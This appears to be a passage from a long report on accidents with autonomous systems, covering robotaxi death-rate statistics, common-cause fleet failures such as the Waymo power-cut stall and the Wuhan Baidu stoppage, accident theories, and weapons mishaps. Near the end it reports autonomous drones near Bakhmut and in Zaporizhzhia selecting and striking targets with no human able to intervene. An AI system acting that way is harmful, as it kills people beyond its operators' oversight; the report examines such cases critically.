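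A different problem with industry-wide rates is that they change when reporting rules do. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American autonomous vehicles had 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But in June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so some of the decrease is due to the rule change.

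### The deaths on record

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a car with no human driver:

- **San Francisco, 19 January 2025.** A speeding Tesla hit a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability, a website, calls it the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car with nobody aboard.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner, according to the crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the road, and a second car hit the rider and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reports.
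- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg isn't on this list because it had an employee at the wheel. In all three cases, a human-driven vehicle struck first. The human benchmark also includes drivers whom somebody else hit, so a fair comparison can leave out these deaths as other people's fault only if it leaves out the same kind of crash from the benchmark.

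Two of the deaths occurred during Waymo's 271.3 million miles. In the areas and years that the IIHS researchers studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six. Two is too few to show that they are safer than human drivers, because the 95% interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them.

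### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a single death. Its true death rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that fits the record. If the rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest plausible r is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

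rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

r ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet causes no more than one death per 100 million miles. That target is close to the death rate of American drivers, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, which drives about 4 million miles a week, needs about 16 months.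 Engineers still cite the study, for example in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026).

But the rule of three applies only when there have been no deaths. After two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance needed rises from 300 million to 630 million miles. For the higher IIHS rate on city streets, about 290 million miles with two deaths would be enough, so Waymo may soon be able to show that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers there. Showing how many fewer will take much longer, because estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years of driving for Waymo's present fleet.

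In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, made the same argument about software that lives depend on, such as an airliner's flight controls. Engineers often set the target for such software at one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that the software meets this target would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years on a thousand computers running continuously. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish such a rate by testing alone. Faster computers don't change this unless the test can also run faster than the real flight.

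### The Bayesian reply

The rule of three ignores what engineers learn about a car before its first mile by testing the brakes, running simulations and driving earlier versions. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge. They first describe what they believe about the death rate (the prior), then update that belief with the car's driving record.

In the simplest version, the prior is stated as a number of miles driven without a death. Suppose the engineers judge that their earlier evidence is equivalent to 200 million such miles. If the cars then drive 100 million real miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 3 divided by 300 million, or one death per 100 million miles. Without the prior, the company would need 300 million real miles without a death to reach that target.

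The mathematics is sound, but two-thirds of the evidence is the engineers' own judgement. If their earlier work should have counted as only 20 million miles, the limit is one death per 40 million miles, and the company would not have discovered the mistake from 100 million miles of good driving. Someone who already doubts the company has no reason to accept its prior.

Simulated crashes are a good example of such earlier evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that it won't make the usual fatal human mistakes. But converting this evidence into a number of miles requires assuming that the simulation is accurate and that the software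 has no fatal mistakes of its own, which would not appear in crashes between human drivers. The Tempe software made a mistake of this kind when it repeatedly discarded its record of where a pedestrian had been.

Minor crashes can also inform the prior. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that researchers need fewer miles to compare the rates of less severe events. But predicting deaths from minor crashes would require a ratio between the two, like Heinrich's ratio for workplace injuries, and nobody has measured one for driverless cars.

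When a driverless car enters a new city, insurers blend its short record there with a longer one from elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) draws on 648 Waymo crashes from four metropolitan areas and three software versions. Split evenly, that would be 54 crashes for each of the 12 combinations of area and version, which is plenty for estimating how often the cars crash, but two deaths split 12 ways would be too few to estimate a death rate for each.

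### Where the mileage argument breaks down

Everything so far assumes that the rate stays constant and that each mile is a separate trial. These assumptions are good enough for ordinary collisions, but they fail for accidents that kill many people, for new software and for new kinds of road.

No one has reported a driverless car accident with ten or more deaths (level 4 on the working scale). By the rule of three, Waymo's record cannot rule out a rate of one such accident per 90 million miles, which for its fleet would be one every five months. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons come from engineering, not from the mileage. A much smaller risk would still matter. A flaw that caused one accident with 50 deaths every 5 billion miles would add one death per 100 million miles, nearly as many as human drivers cause now, yet the fleet would have had a 95% chance of driving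 all its miles so far without such an accident. These calculations also treat each mile as a separate trial, which is wrong if many cars share the flaw.

New software creates a different difficulty, because Waymo pools the miles of all its releases. The company rightly says that this is common practice in safety research and that smaller groups would give weaker statistics, but passengers ride only with the current release. At 4 million miles a week, a release needs about three and a half weeks without a serious crash before its own record can rule out a serious-crash rate as high as that of human drivers. For fatal crashes, it needs about eight months without one, by which time the company will probably have replaced it. If a release made the cars generally worse, minor injuries would soon increase, but they might not if it had one specific fault. The release that sent cars past stopped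 school buses did not affect the injury figures because no collision followed. Waymo says it relies on its safety case, not on the crash record, to decide whether a new release is ready.

The record also covers only some kinds of road and weather. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The cities in the record get hardly any snow, and critics in a Los Angeles Times report cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has too few miles there. Freeways have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians, so the intersection crashes that account for much of Waymo's advantage are rare there, but a car that stops in a lane is much more dangerous. Waymo would need a separate benchmark and count for freeways, and the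 count would start close to zero.

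## How one fault can kill many people

Each fatal crash involving a driverless car so far has killed one person. For an accident to reach level 4 of the working scale (ten or more deaths), something has to multiply the harm.

A single fault can kill more people when the machine has more energy or carries more passengers. If a driverless coach with 50 people aboard goes off a mountain road, all 50 may die, while the same error in a robotaxi can kill only the few people inside it. The number of people nearby also matters. A van that mounts the pavement may hit nobody at four in the morning but twenty people beside a street market. Human drivers also crash coaches and hit crowds, and an engineer can study both dangers by looking at one machine.

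Other dangers come mainly from software. A company can send one programmer's mistake to a thousand cars overnight in a faulty update. Machines can also act faster than people can stop them. If a gun fires ten rounds a second and an officer takes three seconds to react and press the stop button, it will already have fired 30 rounds. Machines can also react to one another. If a driverless lorry brakes for a plastic bag, the lorries behind it have to brake too, and the queue may block a junction that an ambulance needs. Armed machines on opposing sides could provoke one another, with much worse results.

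### A thousand machines with the same average

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several machines fail through one shared fault or one shared circumstance. A small calculation shows why they worry about it so much. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing one person:

expected deaths = 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 a year

That is one death a century on average, whether or not the failures have anything to do with each other.

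If the machines fail independently, the chance that ten particular machines all kill someone in the same year is (1/100,000)^10, or 10^−50. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick ten machines out of 1,000, so the chance of ten deaths in a year is about 2.6 × 10^−27, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose every failure comes from a fault that all the machines share, so either none fails or all do. In any year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, so the average is still 0.01 deaths a year.

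Real fleets lie somewhere in between. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, splits each machine's chance of failure p into two parts:

p = (1 − β)p + βp

The first part covers failures of that machine alone, and the second covers failures that affect every machine at once. If β is 1%, the chance of a shared failure is 1% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year.

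| Failures | Expected deaths a year | Chance of any death in a year | Chance of ten or more deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.01 | about 1 in 100 | about 3 in 10^27 |
| 1% shared | 0.01 | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| All shared | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If 1% of the failures are shared, a year with ten or more deaths becomes nearly 40 billion billion times as likely. The chance is still small, at one in 10 million, but it comes almost entirely from the shared failures. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of the independent failures, expected deaths fall from 0.01 to about 0.0011 a year, but the chance of 1,000 deaths stays the same.

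They would get no warning from the driving record either. A fleet with only independent failures has a 37% chance of going a century without a death, compared with 99.9% for the fleet in which every failure is shared. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, also warn that an autonomous system may cause fewer everyday accidents than the system it replaces and still have a higher maximum loss.

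### Shared faults and shared triggers

The beta-factor model is crude because in it a shared failure affects every machine, and every affected machine kills someone. Suppose a fault stops 1,000 cars from detecting pedestrians for one minute. If 2% of them have someone in their path during that minute and every collision is fatal, 20 people die, which is enough for level 4 but far fewer than the model's 1,000.

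β is also hard to estimate. Engineers in process plants commonly use values between about 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware, based on experience with valves and sensors. Those values are a poor guide for software, because identical copies of a program make the same mistake when they receive the same input. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that the Boeing 787 could lose all its main electrical power if it stayed switched on for 248 days. Duplicating the generator control units gave no protection, because they all ran the same software, with a counter that would overflow in every unit at the same moment. Airlines avoided the failure by switching the power off and on again.

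Using independently written software helps less than one might hope. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 versions of a program independently, then ran a million tests on each. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

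Cars in a fleet are on different streets, though, so they rarely receive the same input, and a fault they all share will usually show up in one car at a time. Many cars will fail together only if something triggers the fault in all of them at once. The trigger may be local, such as the road closure that three Waymo cars entered near Burlingame. Weather can affect a much larger area. CBS News reported that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

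How many failures people can prevent depends on the time between them. If the triggers arrive separately, the first accident is a warning and someone can stop the fleet before the second, but there may be no warning if one trigger reaches every machine at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off. A few seconds after the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew of the Indonesian flight countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

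MCAS was automation rather than autonomy, because it followed a fixed rule while human pilots flew the aircraft. The crashes are still relevant to autonomous machines because every aircraft of the type, about 390 by March 2019, had the same design fault.

Boeing's engineers had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic" on the aviation scale. They assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, although Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Certification practice does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing would have had trouble justifying MCAS's reliance on one sensor if the rating had been higher.

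Every aircraft in the fleet had the design fault, but a sensor had to fail on a particular aircraft to trigger it, so there were two crashes more than four months apart instead of hundreds in one day. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, according to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months after the estimate. Grounding the fleet before then would have saved the 157 people on board. When the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and could act only once for each event.

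### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog of requests built up.

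A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of the company's cars entered the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, each of which lasted at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county's transport authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages rather than cars.

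Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. With more than 2,500 cars, the figure given in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), that is one assistant for about 36 cars. This is plenty when cars need help at random moments, but a queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that each assistant can answer one request a minute. The 70 assistants can then keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the queue grows by ten cars every minute and reaches 600 after an hour.

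Some of the stalled robotaxis then blocked others, according to a blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so somebody may have had to free certain cars before others could move. An assistant who handles each car separately can't easily free them in the right order.

Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. State law now requires an answer within 30 seconds. None of these accounts mentions an injury, so on present evidence the event was at level 1.

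Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo, but Waymo's own account does not mention this. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures.

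Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but the assistants were also a check on the software. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car can now make the same mistake, with less chance that a human will catch it. Adding more assistants instead would keep the check, but they would need a working network.

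A similar stall could kill people in a larger emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. His case is strong because an earthquake would itself be a common cause, which could knock out the power and the mobile network, stall the cars and injure thousands of people within the same minute. Most patients would survive a 40-minute delay to one ambulance, but the same delay to every ambulance in a district could well kill ten people.

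Stalls in which several vehicles stop together also get larger as the fleet grows. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis blocked a street in San Francisco for a couple of hours until employees moved them (Thieme et al.).

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police. One man told Jiemian News that he was stuck on an elevated ring road and that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind.

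Two unofficial explanations have circulated. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed a "minimum risk" rule that made them stop where they were. *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews that cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says investigators' preliminary finding was that Baidu engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop so that they could collect data. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although its cars had started to reappear in outlying districts in August.

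Either way, this was a common-cause failure, but the two versions call for different repairs. If the cars lost their connection, they need to be able to pull over safely without it. A mandatory Chinese standard, completed in draft in June 2026, would require a car's own system to cope when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The standard would do little to protect against a bad order that engineers send over a working connection. To reduce that risk, Baidu would have to limit who can command the fleet and how many cars one command can reach.

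China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Permits resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally. A city that licenses several companies with separate systems gets some protection from an outage at one of them, as long as the companies don't all depend on the same network or map.

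The failure didn't stop every Baidu car either. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so about a tenth of them would have stopped. The Straits Times reports only hundreds of Apollo Go cars in all of China, so the share may have been much larger.

Collisions alone would have reached level 4 only if roughly one in ten of the 100 stopped cars had been involved in a death. That seems unlikely for one evening in slow or heavy traffic. Reaching level 4 would be more likely if thousands of cars stopped on fast, unlit roads.

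### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have severe accidents no matter how carefully people run them. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. Together, these small problems wrecked the reactor.

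Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly and with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures, and Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both. He also thought that adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were built into the system, not because they were frequent.

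The reply came from researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few disasters, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier's flight deck is complex and tightly coupled, with jets landing about a minute apart beside fuel and bombs. Yet its crew shifts between central and local authority as conditions change. Officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. These "high-reliability organisations" also defer to whoever knows most about a problem, and they study small mistakes before they become large ones.

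American submarines are probably the best evidence that organisation makes a substantial difference to safety. In 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, and the Navy responded with strict checks on every part that keeps water out. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half-century, but has lost only one since, and that boat had not been through the full programme of checks.

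But carriers and submarines may not be typical. Their crews train constantly, and in peacetime the Navy can put safety ahead of speed and cost. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability view to do well, but found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better.

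In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both theories start too late in a system's life. He points out that they concentrate on the organisation that operates the system, although contractors and procurement officials have usually made the main safety decisions years before. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributes 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

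The American military has usually bought software using the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and users first try the system near the end. Ding thinks this leads to accidents by producing confusing screens and controls, leaving weaknesses undiscovered because developers don't know how soldiers will use the system, and making known problems too expensive to fix. At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery's timing had drifted during long continuous use, so it failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they had not expected anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it.

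He tests the argument on an airliner shootdown, a series of friendly-fire incidents, a ship collision and the software behind the 2021 Kabul airlift. The first three are a fairly demanding test because other writers had already used them to illustrate the rival theories. But all four cases are American, and he doesn't compare them with the many waterfall systems that never had a serious accident. So he can show that early decisions contributed to these accidents, but not how much such decisions raise the risk in general. He also accepts that the causes overlap, and that one of the friendly-fire incidents involved an unexpected interaction of the kind Perrow describes.

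### What the theories imply for large fleets

On Perrow's view, a fleet that relies on shared servers, maps and assistants will sooner or later fail as a whole in a way nobody foresaw, and backups may create new ways to fail. On the high-reliability view, two companies with identical cars could have very different safety records, depending on how well they train for emergencies and whether people at the scene can take charge. If Ding is right, investigators will usually trace a fleet-wide failure to an old design decision, often one somebody had already questioned.

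The 737 MAX fits Ding's account best. The weakness of relying on one sensor was easy to understand, and a Boeing engineer had asked about it in 2015. The second crash also supports the high-reliability researchers, because regulators and Boeing could have learned from the first but were too slow.

The San Francisco case provides some evidence for all three theories. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, but they became the bottleneck in the power cut, as Perrow would have expected of a safety device. But power cuts are foreseeable. Waymo says it set up the requests during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet, so the company had also left an old design decision in place for too long. The 53 minutes on hold were a failure of organisation. Nobody can use the Wuhan case to decide between the theories until Baidu or the authorities publish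 its cause.

Ding's preferred remedy is to release software often and get early feedback from users. Frequent releases let a company fix faults sooner, but they need some care with robotaxis because each one can introduce a new fault into every car. Robotaxi makers already update their software often, and one update caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. Ding's advice to involve users early applies better to robotaxis. Those users would include fire crews and police officers, who could have told Waymo what they need from a hotline.

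Perrow's claim that tight coupling can turn a small problem into a fleet-wide one has good support. His stronger claim, that such accidents are inevitable, is almost impossible to test because he doesn't say how often they should happen. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million is inevitable if the fleet runs forever, but it is very unlikely to happen in the time a real fleet operates.

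In all of these robotaxi failures the cars stopped, which is usually the less dangerous way for a car to fail. No company has reported a fault that made a large part of its fleet keep moving when it should have braked, and no one can estimate from the stalls how likely such a fault is.

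## Accidents with automated and autonomous weapons

Weapons with automated tracking or targeting have killed hundreds of people by accident, most in a single event. In the older cases, people usually made or approved the decision to fire, relying on information from a computer. Detailed reports of weapons choosing their own targets and killing people, with nobody able to intervene, first appeared in 2026, and the evidence is incomplete.

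### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, tracked the airliner but could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. According to the official inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an operator picked up an identification signal of the kind Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced the aircraft as an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. The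 captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide, and fired two missiles when the aircraft was about nine miles away.

The investigators found that Aegis had collected accurate data. Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then an operator began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might, although it was climbing. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

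Nobody has established why the operator got this wrong. The Navy and Congress favoured "scenario fulfilment", meaning that a crew expecting an attack misread the evidence to fit that expectation. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and poor displays, according to *Machine Failing*. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

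Another explanation is that a sailor read the wrong aircraft's data. The *Vincennes* and a nearby American ship had given the airliner different identifying numbers. In a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, Aegis kept the other ship's number without alerting the crew to the change, and reused the *Vincennes*'s number for an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data for an aircraft that really was descending.

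The F-14 signal is also disputed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that a console had registered it at least once. He thought it might have come from another aircraft near Bandar Abbas, because the operator had to move the search area by hand as the airliner flew. Snopes says no console showed such a signal. It also notes that the crew called on military and civilian emergency frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner was most likely to answer.

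Crowe concluded that Iran bore the main responsibility, because its boats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into the fighting. He found no culpable conduct on the ship, and nobody faced discipline. He also argued that the false altitude reports probably made no difference, since an unidentified aircraft was approaching without answering warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. That describes the captain's dilemma fairly, but if a crew may fire at any aircraft it can't identify in time, its safety record depends heavily on how quickly it can identify airliners. Crowe recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

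The crew had not had realistic practice either. Three weeks after the shootdown, Congress's auditors reported that crews in Aegis tests could work out roughly when simulated threats would appear, and from which direction. The auditors had finished their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight is unlikely to have shaped what people told them.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and a friendly aircraft attacked a third battery.

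On 23 March a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, rather than just the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery had no working link to its headquarters, where officers could see more of the airspace.

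Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, presumably because his instruments showed only that an air-defence radar was tracking him. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot radars working close together had produced false missile tracks. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer reacted to one of these tracks by ordering the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

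The false tracks may have been hard to foresee, but Patriot's trouble telling friend from foe had already come up in training exercises. Pilots disliked flying near the batteries because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft. A Pentagon task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. The Army's research laboratory began its own review by asking whether the operators had been alert enough. After studying 20 years of Patriot's development, it warned against blaming them too much.

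### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of friendly guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than ten. A computer could aim the gun, and the press soon wrote about a robot cannon running amok. A military spokesman initially said the gun appeared to have jammed before it began firing uncontrollably. The military later blamed a mechanical failure.

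If the fault was mechanical, the computer did not choose a target, and the accident is weak evidence about autonomy. A software fault would be more worrying for other computer-aimed guns. The crew had almost no time to react, because the gun fires about 18 rounds a second. A steel stop that kept the barrels from pointing at the neighbouring guns would have protected the soldiers at those guns, whether the fault was mechanical or in the software.

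### Recent friendly fire and failed tests

In December 2024 another cruiser with Aegis, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both airmen ejected and survived, which puts the accident at level 2 of the working scale. It could easily have been level 3, because a second missile narrowly missed another jet. The Navy's investigation described problems with the ship's friend-or-foe equipment and a crew that had lost track of friendly aircraft. As on the *Vincennes* 36 years earlier, the crew decided to fire, and better computers had not solved the problem of identification.

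Uncrewed boats have had accidents in tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a software fault had left an American drone boat stalled off California, and that another drone boat then hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. In a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but declined medical care. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that more than a dozen drone boats had stopped responding properly during a Navy exercise in May 2025 and sat idle in the water. An idle boat, like a stalled robotaxi, is usually less dangerous than one that moves unexpectedly, unless it is drifting in a shipping lane or under fire.

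All of these boat accidents were at level 1, though a capsized boat can drown its crew. The public learned of the collision several weeks later, from videos Reuters obtained.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* published a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, ten quadcopters were sent to an area on the front in a test of a mode their users called "Terminator". They searched the area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators could not see the drones' video or intervene. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and their pilots concluded that the test had killed several soldiers and destroyed a lorry.

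The evidence for this is weak. It comes from one man in the drone business who, according to Holovne v Ukraini, another Ukrainian news site, was not present. There is no video of the attack. The people whose bodies were seen from the air afterwards could have been killed by artillery or piloted drones, which were killing people on that front every day. The timing is also odd, because Glavcom places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was the side attacking there.

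Ukraine has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine's official position is that a human must take part in selecting and attacking targets, so confirming the test would mean admitting that someone broke the rules. Its silence is therefore poor evidence either way. An earlier claim about a Turkish drone in Libya was even weaker, because a 2021 UN report raised only the possibility that the drone had attacked autonomously, and nobody confirmed a death.

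If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the deaths were not accidental, because the drones killed the kind of people their users wanted to kill. But the users could not have noticed an accident. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The drones could have killed a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, and a drone that flew over afterwards might have shown only another body.

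### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had sent it towards a petrol station 14 km from the front without designating a target there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Its software probably chose the station's propane tanks. The drone missed them, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

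That reconstruction comes from a *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August. Many outlets repeated it, often in stronger terms, but added little evidence. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators, who had good access to the wreckage. But Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

| Claim | Main evidence | How sure it is |
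|---|---|---|
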